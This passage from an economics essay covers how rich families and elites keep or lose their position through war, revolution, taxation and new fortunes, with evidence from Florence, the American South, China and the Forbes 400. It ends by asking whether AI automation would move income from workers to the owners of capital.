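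Schumpeter did not expect turnover at the top to last forever. He thought that large corporations would gradually turn innovation into routine work for salaried specialists. Entrepreneurs would then lose their function, as knights had, the capitalist class would lose its social importance, and socialism would probably follow. Trammell and Patel start from a similar premise, that people will stop being the source of innovation, but they expect the owners of capital to keep everything. Schumpeter assumed that a class without a useful function loses its position. The history of the nobility only partly supports him, since British landowners remained very rich for centuries after they stopped fighting on horseback.

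### War, revolution, collapse and plague

Mosca, Pareto and Schumpeter described pressures that build up inside a society. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that such pressures have hardly ever reduced inequality by much. He finds that, since the Stone Age, large and lasting reductions have followed one of four kinds of violent shock: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal epidemics.

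Japan is his most striking example of mass war. The top 1% received 19.9% of reported income before tax in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945. During the war the government controlled rents, dividends and executive pay, while inflation and bombing destroyed wealth. The American occupation then imposed a property tax of up to 90% on the largest fortunes, broke up the family-owned industrial conglomerates and forced landlords to sell farmland to their tenants. Pareto's formula implies that α, which he thought was constant, rose from about 1.5 in 1938 to about 2.5 in 1945.

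Epidemics reduced inequality by making workers scarce. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded by binding peasants to the land, and wages did not rise in the same way. The distribution of power affected the result, as it may have done in the factories of nineteenth-century Britain.

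State collapse can remove an elite more thoroughly. For centuries, a few great families had supplied the Chinese empire with high officials. Then, around the beginning of 881, the rebel Huang Chao captured the Tang dynasty's capital. The historian Nicolas Tackett traced these families through tomb epitaphs and found that they almost vanish from the record over the next few decades. Most lived in or near the two capitals, where the fighting and massacres were worst.

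Scheidel's argument is about economic concentration, but violence can also replace the people at the top without reducing inequality. After the Norman Conquest of 1066, King William gave the estates of English nobles to his Norman followers. By 1086 English lords held only around a twentieth of the country's land, but landownership was at least as concentrated as before and the peasants had not benefited.

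Some critics think Scheidel overstates the role of violence. The economist Daniel Waldenström, in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), attributes most of the fall in European wealth inequality during the twentieth century to ordinary people buying homes and saving for pensions, which reduced the share held by the rich without the rich having to become poorer. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet the share of private wealth owned by its richest 1% fell from about half in the early twentieth century to about a fifth by the 1970s. Scheidel answers that Sweden mobilised heavily in case of invasion, and that wartime solidarity helped its reformers. This is plausible, but the theory becomes much harder to test if a war can count as a cause in a country that avoided it.

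Epidemics do not always reduce inequality either. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that wealth in northern Italy became less concentrated after the Black Death but not after the equally severe plague of 1630. By then, many rich families had adopted legal arrangements that prevented heirs from dividing or selling the main estate, so sudden deaths no longer broke up their property.

Scheidel is probably right that peaceful policies rarely produced large reductions in inequality before 1914. But few governments then could have collected a steep income tax, and hardly any answered to poor voters. There is only about a century of evidence on what mass democracies can do to reduce inequality without a catastrophe.

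### Families that recovered

Even a revolution that takes an elite's property may not keep its families out of the elite for long. The economist Alberto Alesina and co-authors tested this in China in *Persistence through Revolutions*, a 2020 working paper. During the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Communist Party redistributed over 40% of the country's farmland and gave each rural family a class label. Activists killed many landlords. During the Cultural Revolution, officials used the labels to keep landlords' descendants out of good schools and jobs.

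The researchers used the labels to identify families who had been rich before the revolution. They combined local archives with modern household surveys and compared the descendants of landlords and rich peasants with other people. The old elite's advantage had largely disappeared in the generation that grew up under Mao Zedong, but it returned in their children's generation. Almost half a century after the upheavals, people whose grandparents had belonged to the elite earned 16% more than others and had over 11% more years of schooling.

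The researchers think that families passed on knowledge, attitudes and kinship ties, which land reform could not confiscate. The result is surprising because few governments have tried harder to prevent it. But the recovery was partial. Landlords had owned several times as much land per head as their neighbours, a much larger gap than the 16% difference in income. The surveys also miss families who fled abroad or left no descendants. The old elite's grandchildren did better than their neighbours on average, but this does not mean the same families returned to the top.

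The American South is another test case. In 1860, enslavers there held nearly four million people as property, and the assessed value of those people made up nearly half of the region's wealth. Emancipation ended this ownership, without compensation for the owners of most of them. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied the consequences by tracing white Southern families through the censuses of 1860, 1870, 1900 and 1940.

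One study compared families who were equally rich in 1860 but held their wealth in different forms. For example, of two households each worth $20,000, one might have held $15,000 in enslaved people and $5,000 in land, and the other the reverse. Emancipation took three times as much from the first as from the second, so the difference between their descendants gives an estimate of the effect of the loss.

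In 1870, families who had held more of their wealth in enslaved people were much poorer than their counterparts. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had done so completely by 1940. Marriage and contacts with other elite families seem to have helped more than inherited skill did. The later censuses did not record total wealth, so the study relied on proxies such as occupation. It also measures recovery only against other white Southerners, in a region that had fallen well behind the North. The freed people, whose unpaid work had produced much of this wealth, mostly got neither land nor compensation.

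In both countries the families recovered through education, habits, relatives and friends, which people keep when they lose their property. The grandchildren in China recovered largely by earning more, and an earlier draft of the Southern study found that slaveholders' sons had moved into white-collar jobs. Neither route would help much if human work no longer earned a wage, and a family that lost its capital might then never recover.

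### Keeping control after losing formal power

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer a different explanation for why elite power persists. They distinguish formal power, which constitutions and elections allocate, from informal power, which people get by lobbying, bribing or using force. When an elite loses formal power, it has a reason to seek more informal power.

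In their model, an elite of M landowners wants laws that keep labour cheap, and a much larger number of citizens wants a free labour market. Each landowner spends an amount θ on informal power, and φ measures how much power a unit of spending buys. The citizens' strength consists of luck, which varies from year to year, plus an extra advantage η if the country is a democracy. The elite wins in any year when the citizens' luck is below

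x = φMθ without democracy, or

x = φMθ − η with democracy.

A landowner keeps spending until one more unit costs as much as it is likely to bring in. This happens when

φ × f(x) × G = 1,

where f(x) is the probability density of luck at the threshold x, and G is what one landowner gains from winning, including the benefit of starting the next year without democracy. Nothing in this condition depends directly on whether the country is a democracy now. The landowners therefore choose the same x in both cases, and they win equally often. The only difference is what they pay. In a democracy each of them spends η / (φM) more. If there are ten landowners, φ is 1 and democracy gives the citizens an advantage of 50, each landowner spends an extra 5 and the reform changes nothing about who gets their way.

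This complete cancellation depends on citizens not paying for a counter-campaign, since each would bear the cost while millions shared the benefit. It also depends on landowners being able to afford the extra spending, and on money buying as much influence in a democracy as elsewhere. If a secret ballot or honest courts reduce that influence under democracy (a smaller φ), the elite wins less often. A small elite has an advantage because each member receives a larger share of the gain from winning and is more willing to pay for it.

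Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to the South after the Civil War. Black men gained the vote, but planters and their allies undid much of the change with poll taxes, literacy tests, violence and laws that made it hard for workers to leave. The historian Jonathan Wiener found that 43% of the largest landowners in a group of Alabama counties in 1860 were still in that elite in 1870. The figure for the 1850s was 47%, so defeat and emancipation had hardly raised the rate of turnover.

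The arrangement did end. By the 1960s machines were picking most of the cotton, so landowners had less to gain from cheap labour, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought federal enforcement. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in 2014 that after the act removed literacy tests, state funding rose more in the affected counties with more Black residents. Formal power mattered a good deal once informal power could no longer cancel it. The model treats the elite as a fixed group, so it is better at explaining why an unequal arrangement persists than why particular families stay at the top.

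### Causes of turnover

These theories and cases suggest seven main causes of turnover. Rich families have found ways of resisting most of them.

- Death and divided inheritance break up fortunes. If every heir has three children and divides the estate equally, each great-grandchild gets one twenty-seventh of it. To keep each heir as rich as the parent, the fortune would have to grow by about 3.7% a year, after spending, for a thirty-year generation. English landowners avoided the problem by leaving most of the estate to the eldest son, while the French civil code of 1804 required parents to divide most of theirs among their children.
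- Heirs may have less ability than the founder, or less interest in the business. Trusts and hired managers protect them from their own mistakes, and an heir who owns a small part of many companies does not have to be good at running any of them.
- New industries create rivals to old fortunes, unless the old families buy into them or marry into them. In 1895 the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt married the Duke of Marlborough, and her family's railway stock helped to pay for his palace.
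- War can destroy property, justify very high taxes or hand an elite's estates to the victors. In most wars before the twentieth century, the winning side's elite became richer.
- Revolution cancels legal ownership and may kill or exile the owners. The survivors' education and connections can bring their families back within two generations.
- Taxation can shrink a fortune without violence. Britain's top rate of tax on estates was 8% in 1894 and 80% by 1949, and many families sold their country houses. Others gave property away well before they died, which allowed them to escape the tax.
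- Political reform can change who may own things or who makes the rules. Japan's land reform reduced the share of farmland worked by tenants from about 46% to about 10% within a few years. An occupying army was in charge, so the landlords had little chance to buy back their influence in the way Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

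## How long fortunes and families have stayed at the top

Death, divided estates, taxes and new industries can push families out of the top, but theorists such as Pareto and Schumpeter had little data on how quickly this happens. Measuring it requires following the same people or families for decades, and few records make that possible. Researchers have used surnames, linked censuses, magazine lists of the very rich and long-running household surveys. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some studies followed a few hundred people and others a whole city or country.

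### Florence over six centuries

In 1427 the Republic of Florence, short of money after its wars with Milan, surveyed its inhabitants' property to tax them. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares that survey with the city's tax records for 2011. Barone and Mocetti had no family trees connecting the two, so they matched people by surname. Italy has an unusually large number of surnames, and those in the study were on average nearly six times as common in Florence as in the whole country. A Florentine taxpayer with one of these names is therefore more likely than other taxpayers to descend from someone who had that name in the city in 1427.

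Barone and Mocetti estimated what people with each surname typically earned in 1427, allowing for age and sex. They then checked whether people with the higher-earning surnames of 1427 also earned more in 2011. They could match about 800 surnames, covering 52,000 taxpayers, or about a quarter of the Italian taxpayers living in the city.

The earnings elasticity was about 0.04, which means that if one family's ancestors earned twice as much as another's, its descendants now earn about 3% more. People descended from a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more than people descended from a family at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of 12%.

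These gaps are small, but standard estimates of social mobility imply that they should not exist at all. The elasticity between parents and children in Italy today is about 0.5. If a parent earns 10% more than the neighbours, the child will earn about 5% more, the grandchild 2.5% more, and so on. Over the twenty or so generations since 1427, the remaining elasticity would be

0.5^20 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one millionth. To end up with 0.04 instead, each generation would have to pass on a fraction of

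0.04^(1/20) ≈ 0.85.

Barone and Mocetti think mobility was much lower before industrialisation. If the elasticity fell gradually to 0.5 during the twentieth century, it must have been slightly above 0.9 in the centuries before. They also found that surnames accounted for much more of the variation in incomes in the fifteenth century than they do now, which supports this explanation. But grandparents may also help their grandchildren directly, or families may pass on some lasting advantage that any one person's earnings reflect only loosely. The data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

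The result is unlikely to be an accident of matching families by surname. When Barone and Mocetti reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced an elasticity as large as the real one. A more serious problem is that more than half of the surnames in the 1427 survey have no match in the 2011 data, because families died out or moved away, or because their surnames became too rare for the tax office to release the records. If ancestry is assumed to have made no difference in these missing families, the elasticity falls to 0.016, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The data are also rough, since the 1427 earnings are estimated from people's occupations and the 2011 wealth from property income.

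Even if the estimate of 0.04 is right, ancestors' earnings explain less than 1% of the differences in earnings between surnames today. An advantage can apparently last six centuries, but this does not mean the same families have been on top throughout. The sample was too small to study the very rich separately, so Barone and Mocetti divided families into thirds.

### The American top 1%

In *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, Kalsi and Ward (2025) studied the top of the wealth distribution directly by linking the census records of tens of millions of Americans between 1850 and 1940. The period includes the Gilded Age, the decades after the Civil War when railway, oil and steel magnates built enormous fortunes. The censuses of 1850 to 1870 asked people what their property was worth, and those of 1930 and 1940 asked homeowners what their homes were worth. For the years in between, Kalsi and Ward used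 having two or more live-in servants as a sign of wealth. At most 0.6% of households had that many.

Research found very high turnover at the top in the United States. Ten years later, 72% of people in the top 1% were no longer in it, and 85% of those in the top 0.1% had left that group. Among households with several servants, 71% no longer had several at the next census. The Civil War and the Great Depression do not explain this turnover, because 71% of the top 1% also dropped out during the relatively calm 1850s.

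However, the places where the rich were secure changed. In Alabama, only 31% of the top 1% dropped out of that group during the 1850s, compared with 84% in New York. In the 1860s, after Confederate defeat and emancipation, between 85% and 98% dropped out across much of the South.

Among people whose grandfather had been in the top 1%, 93% were not in it themselves. Even among those whose grandfathers on both sides had been in it, about 87% were not. This is consistent with the finding that the grandsons of slaveholders caught up with other white Southerners, because catching up with comparable families is much easier than reaching the top 1%. More than 95% of the grandchildren of the Deep South's richest men did not reach it.

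A rich grandfather still greatly improved a grandchild's chance of reaching the top 1%. Of those whose grandfathers were at the 98th percentile of wealth, 3.7% reached it, compared with 13.5% of those whose grandfathers were among the richest one in two thousand. Below the 90th percentile, a grandfather's wealth hardly affected a grandchild's chance.

Errors in the data probably exaggerate the turnover. If a computer links a rich John Smith in 1860 to a different John Smith in 1870, the first one appears to have lost his fortune. Kalsi and Ward therefore repeated the analysis using only households in which they could link at least two people, and the share who dropped out fell to 69%. Mistakes in copying old handwriting also affect the results. Between 6% and 12% of the people in the top 1% would have been outside it in a different transcription of the same census pages.

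Home values are also a poor guide to the wealth of people who own mostly shares. An heir who rented a Manhattan apartment in 1940 and lived on dividends would have had no home value to record. But a modern survey that records total wealth gives a similar result: about 70% of Americans in its top 1% in 2011 had left it by 2021. The survey includes very few people in the top 1% and misses the richest households, so the exact rate is uncertain. Even if the true figure were 50%, the top 1% would still be far from a fixed group.

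### The Forbes 400

*Forbes* magazine has published a list of the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. The best-known count of how many stayed on it is in McBride's *Thomas Piketty's False Depiction of Wealth in America*, a report for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment. The 2013 list still included 73 of the 400 people on the 1987 list and 35 of those on the 1982 list.

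According to Zheng (2021), about 10% of the members drop off each year, and 20% of the people on the 1982 list had family on the list in 2018. These two figures are hard to reconcile if everyone is equally likely to leave. With a 10% chance of leaving each year, the share of the original members remaining after 36 years would be

0.9^36 ≈ 0.02,

or about nine people out of 400. By the same calculation only 26 of the 1987 members should have lasted until 2013, but 73 did.

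The most likely explanation is that the list contains a stable core and a larger group that changes quickly. Suppose that 100 of the original members had a 1% chance of leaving each year and the other 300 had a 13% chance. The average would start at 10%, but about 72 people would remain after 36 years, nearly all of them from the stable core. A substantial number of people can therefore be quite safe in their position even when the average exit rate is high. Part of the gap also arises because Zheng's 20% counts families, while the yearly exit rate counts individual members. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, left the list when he died in 1992, but his heirs held the sixth to ninth places in 2013.

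The family backgrounds of the people on the list have also changed. McBride cites the economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh, who found that 60% of the members in 1982 had grown up wealthy, but only 32% in 2011. Over the same period, the share who were the first generation of their family to run their business rose from 40% to 69%. However, the share who grew up with some family money, which Kaplan and Rauh compare to the upper middle class, rose by about as much as the share from wealthy families fell, so most of the newcomers did not start out poor.

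### Do the rich get poorer?

In a 2015 article subtitled "The Rich Get Poorer", Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu took such counts as evidence against the idea of dynastic wealth. They argued that large fortunes tend to shrink relative to the economy because their owners spend money, pay taxes, give to charity, invest badly and divide what is left among their heirs. McBride similarly calculates that if everyone who left the list between 1987 and 2013 had just under the $1.3 billion needed to stay on it, the average member's wealth would have grown by 2.4% a year after inflation. If they had half that much, it would have grown by 0.2% a year.

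In 2017, the sociologists Philipp Korom, Mark Lutter and Jens Beckert used the same lists and reached a different conclusion. They agreed that entrepreneurs had become more common, but found that family wealth still protected people from dropping off them.

These findings are compatible, because Arnott and his co-authors describe what happens to rich people on average, while Korom and his co-authors compare rich people with one another. The typical rich person may lose ground while those with family fortunes lose it more slowly. Some loss is also almost inevitable, because any list of the richest people includes many whose companies happen to be doing unusually well that year.

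McBride offers some evidence that heirs do worse than entrepreneurs. All sixteen heirs to the du Pont chemical fortune and all five heirs to the Hearst newspaper fortune on the 1987 list had left it by 2013, and none of the ten members whose wealth had grown fastest was an heir. But McBride could calculate growth rates only for the 73 people still on the list, so the comparison leaves out entrepreneurs whose companies failed. An entrepreneur with everything in one company is more likely than an heir with a varied portfolio to become far richer or to lose nearly everything.

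McBride also treats growth in wealth as if it were the return on investments. Someone who earns 8% a year and gives most of that return away will slip down the Forbes 400 without having invested badly. A family that splits $4 billion among eight children may drop off the list while remaining extremely rich. Leaving the list is good evidence that someone lost their rank, but weak evidence that their family lost much of its wealth or influence.

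### How new fortunes increase concentration

The economist Thomas Piketty, whom McBride was criticising, calculated that the world's largest fortunes grew by more than 6% a year between 1987 and 2013. McBride's estimate for rich Americans is at most 2.4%. The estimates differ mainly because Piketty measured the wealth of whoever was at the top in each year, while McBride followed the people who were there in 1987.

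Wealth can become more concentrated even if the people who were richest at the start become poorer as a group. Suppose Ann has $10 billion, Bob has $5 billion and Carol has $4 billion. The next year Ann still has $10 billion, but Bob has fallen to $2 billion and Carol has risen to $8 billion. The combined wealth of Ann and Bob, the original richest two, has fallen by 20%, from $15 billion to $12 billion. But the richest two are now Ann and Carol, who hold $18 billion, 20% more than the richest two held the year before.

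Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, turned this observation into a method. He divides the growth of the top group's share into three parts:

growth of top share = within + between + demography.

The within term is how much faster the existing members' fortunes grow than the economy. In the example it is −20%. The between term is the gain from replacing people who drop out with people who are now richer. In the example it is +40%, because Carol has $6 billion more than Bob and the group started with $15 billion. The demography term covers deaths and population growth.

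Gomez applied the method to the Forbes list and found that the between term, which captures new fortunes displacing old ones, accounts for about half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality. The growth of existing fortunes therefore explains only part of the rise.

Gomez's *Supplement to "Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares"* (2023) also compares three countries from 2010 to 2017, with figures in percent per year. For China and Russia, the figures cover only the top slice of the population that contained 50 billionaires in 2010.

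| Source of growth | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fortunes (within) | −2.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| New fortunes replacing old ones (between) | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Deaths and population growth (demography) | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Total growth of the top share | 1.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

In China, existing billionaires fell behind the average person even as wealth became more concentrated. Their wealth grew by 9.1% a year, while the average person's grew by 11.9%, but new billionaires more than made up the difference. In Russia, the people already at the top pulled away from everyone else. The estimates of how much newcomers contributed are fairly precise, but seven years and 50 people are too few to measure well how existing fortunes grew relative to average wealth.

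In the United States, newcomers added much less in those years than they had in the 1980s. An earlier draft, Gomez's *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016), which he revised in 2019, put the yearly contribution of displacement at 3.2% in the 1980s and 1.5% in the 2010s. He explained the decline with a formula:

displacement ≈ ½ × (ζ − 1) × ν².

In the formula, ν (nu) measures how much the growth of fortunes varies among rich people. ζ (zeta) is the equivalent of Pareto's α for wealth, so a lower ζ means more concentration. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, ν fell from about 28% to 23% and ζ from 1.8 to 1.4. The formula gives about 3.1% a year for the first period and 1.1% for the second, reasonably close to what Gomez measured.

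About half of the decline occurred because fortunes, like the returns of individual companies, had become less volatile. The rest occurred because wealth was already more concentrated, so newcomers had further to climb. In the extreme case where ζ falls to 1, displacement stops completely, however much individual fortunes rise and fall. Concentration can therefore slow turnover without anyone deliberately blocking newcomers.

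When wealth becomes more concentrated, turnover at the top can rise or fall, depending on the cause. If existing fortunes all grow faster than the economy, their owners become harder to overtake. Concentration can also rise because some fortunes grow rapidly while others collapse, in which case the people at the top change more often. Gomez found that people entering the top group tended to innovate more than those they replaced, which fits Schumpeter's account of where new fortunes come from.

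Before 2012 *Forbes* rarely reported the wealth of people who had dropped off its list, so Gomez had to estimate it. When he tested his method on later years, he estimated that people lost 26% of their wealth in the year they left the list, and the actual figure was 28%. *Forbes* also has to guess at private holdings, and a family fortune spread across trusts is probably harder to find than a founder's shares in a public company.

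### Falling mobility in the rest of the population

Turnover among 400 people is weak evidence of whether ordinary families can move up. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Wealth Mobility in the United States*, studied this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. He ranked people from 1 to 100 by wealth within their own generation, then compared children with their parents at the same age. When one child's parents ranked ten places above another's, that child ranked 3.4 to 3.9 places higher on average. The gap is about 2.7 places in Denmark and Germany, so family background seems to matter more in the United States.

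Parents' rank also matters more than it used to. At ages 40 to 44, the link between parents' and children's ranks was 45% stronger for people born in the late 1970s than for people born around 1960. Positions have also become more stable within a lifetime. In the earliest generation that Van Langenhove followed from their early thirties to their early fifties, 30% of those who started in the top tenth were still there at the end, compared with 46% in the latest generation. Over the same period, it became somewhat easier to leave the bottom fifth.

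Some of the generations in the study include only a few hundred people, so the top tenth may be a few dozen, and a handful of unusual cases could shift its percentages noticeably. The survey recorded wealth only from 1984, so Van Langenhove had to predict earlier wealth from housing and other information, a method that somewhat exaggerates how stable people's positions are. The survey also misses the ultra-rich, so its average wealth is less than half of the average in the Federal Reserve's survey, and it cannot show what happened to the people on the *Forbes* list. But the direction of the trend fits the finding by the economists Ricardo Fernholz and Kara Hagler that mobility within the Forbes 400 has also declined since the 1980s.

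### High turnover and lasting advantage

Members of narrower groups are more likely to drop out, but they have a greater advantage over everyone else. The table compares the share of people who stayed in a group, or whose grandchildren were in it, with the share expected if places were assigned at random.

| Starting group | Later position | Actual share | Share at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans in the top 10% at ages 30–34 | Top 10% at ages 50–54 | 40% | 10% |
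| Grandchildren of men in the American top 1% | Top 1% | 7% | 1% |
| Members of the 1982 Forbes 400 | Forbes 400 in 2013 | 9% | 0.0003% |

Someone on the 1982 Forbes 400 list was very likely to be off it three decades later, but was still more than 25,000 times as likely to be on it as an average household. Both facts reflect how few places there are, with only 400 in a country of more than a hundred million households. Most people who drop off the list remain near the top of the wealth distribution, and their children start well ahead of nearly everybody else.

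The United States could have rising concentration, frequent replacement of its richest people and declining mobility for most families in the same decades because the newcomers did not need to come from the bottom. According to Kaplan and Rauh, they often came from the upper middle class. Van Langenhove found that a child born in the bottom half has only about a 5% chance of reaching the top tenth, and a country with mobility that low can still produce many new billionaires from families in its top fifth.

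## How automation could shift income from workers to owners

If AI replaces human labour, income could move from workers to the people who own the machines, but this would not necessarily happen. For most of the past two centuries, owners who bought more machines ended up paying higher wages.

### Hammers and hands

In Allen's account of nineteenth-century Britain, wages caught up once mills, houses and railways were plentiful enough for their owners to need more workers. Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain the same effect. Wealthy people can keep buying hammers, but each worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than either of the first two. The income from each hammer falls, and the labor of people who can swing one becomes more valuable.

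They also imagine a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Any owner who digs a new one earns more, but the extra water lowers the price a little for everybody. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they will have far more water to sell but will earn less from it in total, and the rest of the population will have gained.

How far this protects workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. Economists call labour and capital gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. At 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel out, so workers' and owners' shares of income stay the same.

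### The capital share in a formula

Economists often describe production with the formula

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) expresses it on a different scale, so ρ is −1 when σ is 0.5 and 0.5 when σ is 2. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a·L^(1−a).

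If firms compete, a unit of capital earns what it adds to output, and so does a worker. The return on capital is then a·(Y/K)^(1/σ), and the wage is (1−a)·(Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiplying the return by K and the wage by L gives the total income of each side, and dividing one total by the other gives

capital income / labour income = (a/(1−a))·(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose a is one-third and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker. Capital then receives 33% of income, whatever the elasticity σ. Now let capital per worker rise 16-fold. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is multiplied by the square root of 16. It rises from ½ to 2, and owners receive two-thirds of all income. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio is divided by 16. It falls to 1/32, and owners receive about 3%.

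| | Output per worker | Wage | Return on capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33% | 33% |
| 16 times the capital, σ = 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 16 times the capital, σ = 1 | 2.52 | 1.68 | 5.2% | 33% |
| 16 times the capital, σ = 2 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 17% | 67% |

With σ at 0.5, owners have 16 times as much capital but together earn 87% less from it. With σ at 2, their combined income rises eightfold. The wage at least doubles in all three cases, because in this formula every extra machine makes workers more productive. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls, so a labour share falling towards zero does not imply that pay will do the same.

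### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital tends to accumulate relative to income when growth is slow, and that capital's share of income tends to rise as it does. Accumulation raises that share only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Piketty put σ between 1.3 and 1.6 over the long run.

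Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, and most of the direct evidence supports them. Michael Knoblach and co-authors reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and put the elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) used differences in local wages to work out how much more machinery individual American factories use when labour is expensive, then added the effect of production moving between factories. They estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

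Trammell and Patel also argue indirectly that capital has not been able to stand in for labour. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares, the opposite of what Piketty's figure implies. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. If capital had been able to stand in for labour, investment could have sustained growth by itself, and each improvement in technology would have made growth permanently faster. The leading economies have instead grown at a roughly steady rate for a very long time.

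Piketty's main evidence for a high elasticity was that capital's share of income dipped instead of rising in the middle of the twentieth century, when Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. Trammell and Patel point out that governments regulated capital heavily in those decades. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found in 2014 that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he left out housing and accounted for depreciation and changing prices.

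Some economists do find an elasticity above 1. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25 in 2014 by comparing trends across many countries. In a newspaper essay, *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, Neiman writes that labour shares had generally fallen most where prices of computing and communications equipment had fallen fastest, whether or not unions were strong. Comparisons between countries can pick up other simultaneous changes, such as growing trade, so the factory evidence is probably the better guide to how firms substitute capital for labour, though it covers only manufacturing in one country.

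Piketty's defenders say that studies of how factories replace workers with machines do not test his claim, because he counts as capital the market value of everything people own, including houses and land. If house prices double, his measure of housing capital doubles even if no houses are built. Piketty wrote in 2015 that changes in relative prices and bargaining power explained recent increases in capital shares better than a single elasticity did. His best-known argument, that inherited fortunes outgrow wages when the return on wealth exceeds the growth rate, does not depend on σ being above 1 either.

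This is a fair defence of the book's argument about inherited wealth. It gives less support to Piketty's claim that capital accumulation by itself raises the capital share, which Trammell and Patel think AI will make true.

### What full automation would change

If robots can swing hammers, owners can buy robots along with the hammers, so extra equipment stays useful however much of it there is. For this reason, Trammell and Patel expect σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, to rise above 1. Capital accumulation by the rich would then no longer reduce owners' share of income, which would instead rise towards 100%.

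Their argument requires full automation, meaning that every good and service, or a close substitute for it, can be produced without human labour, and that capital is abundant. They accept that people might still work in such an economy, perhaps for very high wages. They also accept that AI that falls short of full automation could raise the labour share, because spending would shift towards the tasks that still need people as cheap AI made everything else plentiful. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live music and teaching become more expensive as manufactured goods get cheaper.

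The 2,419 estimates are weak evidence about whether this will happen, because they measure how firms have replaced workers with looms, lorries and office software, none of which could learn a new job. The elasticity that matters for AI is the one between workers and AI systems. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI in an ageing society and finds that an expansion of AI lowers the labour share only if this elasticity is above 1. The model's baseline sets it at 2. A 10% increase in AI capital then cuts the labour share by about 1%, from 53% of output to roughly 52.5%, while wages rise. The model shows that a falling labour share and rising wages can occur together, but it is not evidence that the elasticity is 2.

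### Would the capital share reach 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute capital for labor and raise capital's share of income. But he argues that a rise to 100% requires much stronger assumptions than a rise from 30% to 70% that then stops.

Machines wear out or become obsolete, and people want some reward for saving their money instead of spending it now, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year. Owners therefore keep adding capital only while the return on the next machine exceeds depreciation plus this reward. If the return ever falls to that level, accumulation stops and workers keep whatever share of income they have at that point.

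In the formula with a at one-third and σ at 2, the return on capital starts at 33% and falls as capital accumulates, but it never drops below a², which is 1/9 or about 11%. If depreciation is 10% and savers want 4% after depreciation, accumulation ends when the return falls to 14%. By then, capital per worker has risen about 59-fold, the wage has more than tripled, and owners receive 79% of income.

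If depreciation is only 5%, the required return is 9%, and capital keeps accumulating indefinitely. After capital per worker has risen a thousandfold, the wage is 11 times its starting level, but owners receive 94% of income, and their share continues to rise towards 100%. The same formula can therefore produce both Trammell and Patel's result and Albrecht's, with a difference of five percentage points in how fast machines lose their value.

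The exact figures are only illustrative. The starting economy has capital worth one year's output, whereas rich countries have several years' worth, so actual returns are lower. The floor also depends heavily on the elasticity, rising from about 4% when σ is 1.5 to 19% when σ is 3. If technology doubles the output of every machine, the floor doubles.

Albrecht thinks the condition is unlikely to hold because AI equipment loses value so quickly. In his example, it depreciates by 30% a year and savers want 3%, so the return has to stay above 33% forever. But most of that 30% is obsolescence, which happens because next year's chip does more for the same money, and this somewhat weakens his conclusion. Suppose a chip costs $100 today and the same computing will cost $75 next year. The owner has to earn about $33 this year to cover interest, wear and the fall in price. Next year's owner can supply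 the same computing for about $25, and the owner after that for about $19. The required return stays at 33% of the chip's price, but the income a given amount of computing has to bring in keeps falling. If progress ends, so does the rapid obsolescence. Fast depreciation can therefore slow accumulation, but it is not a lasting reason for it to stop.

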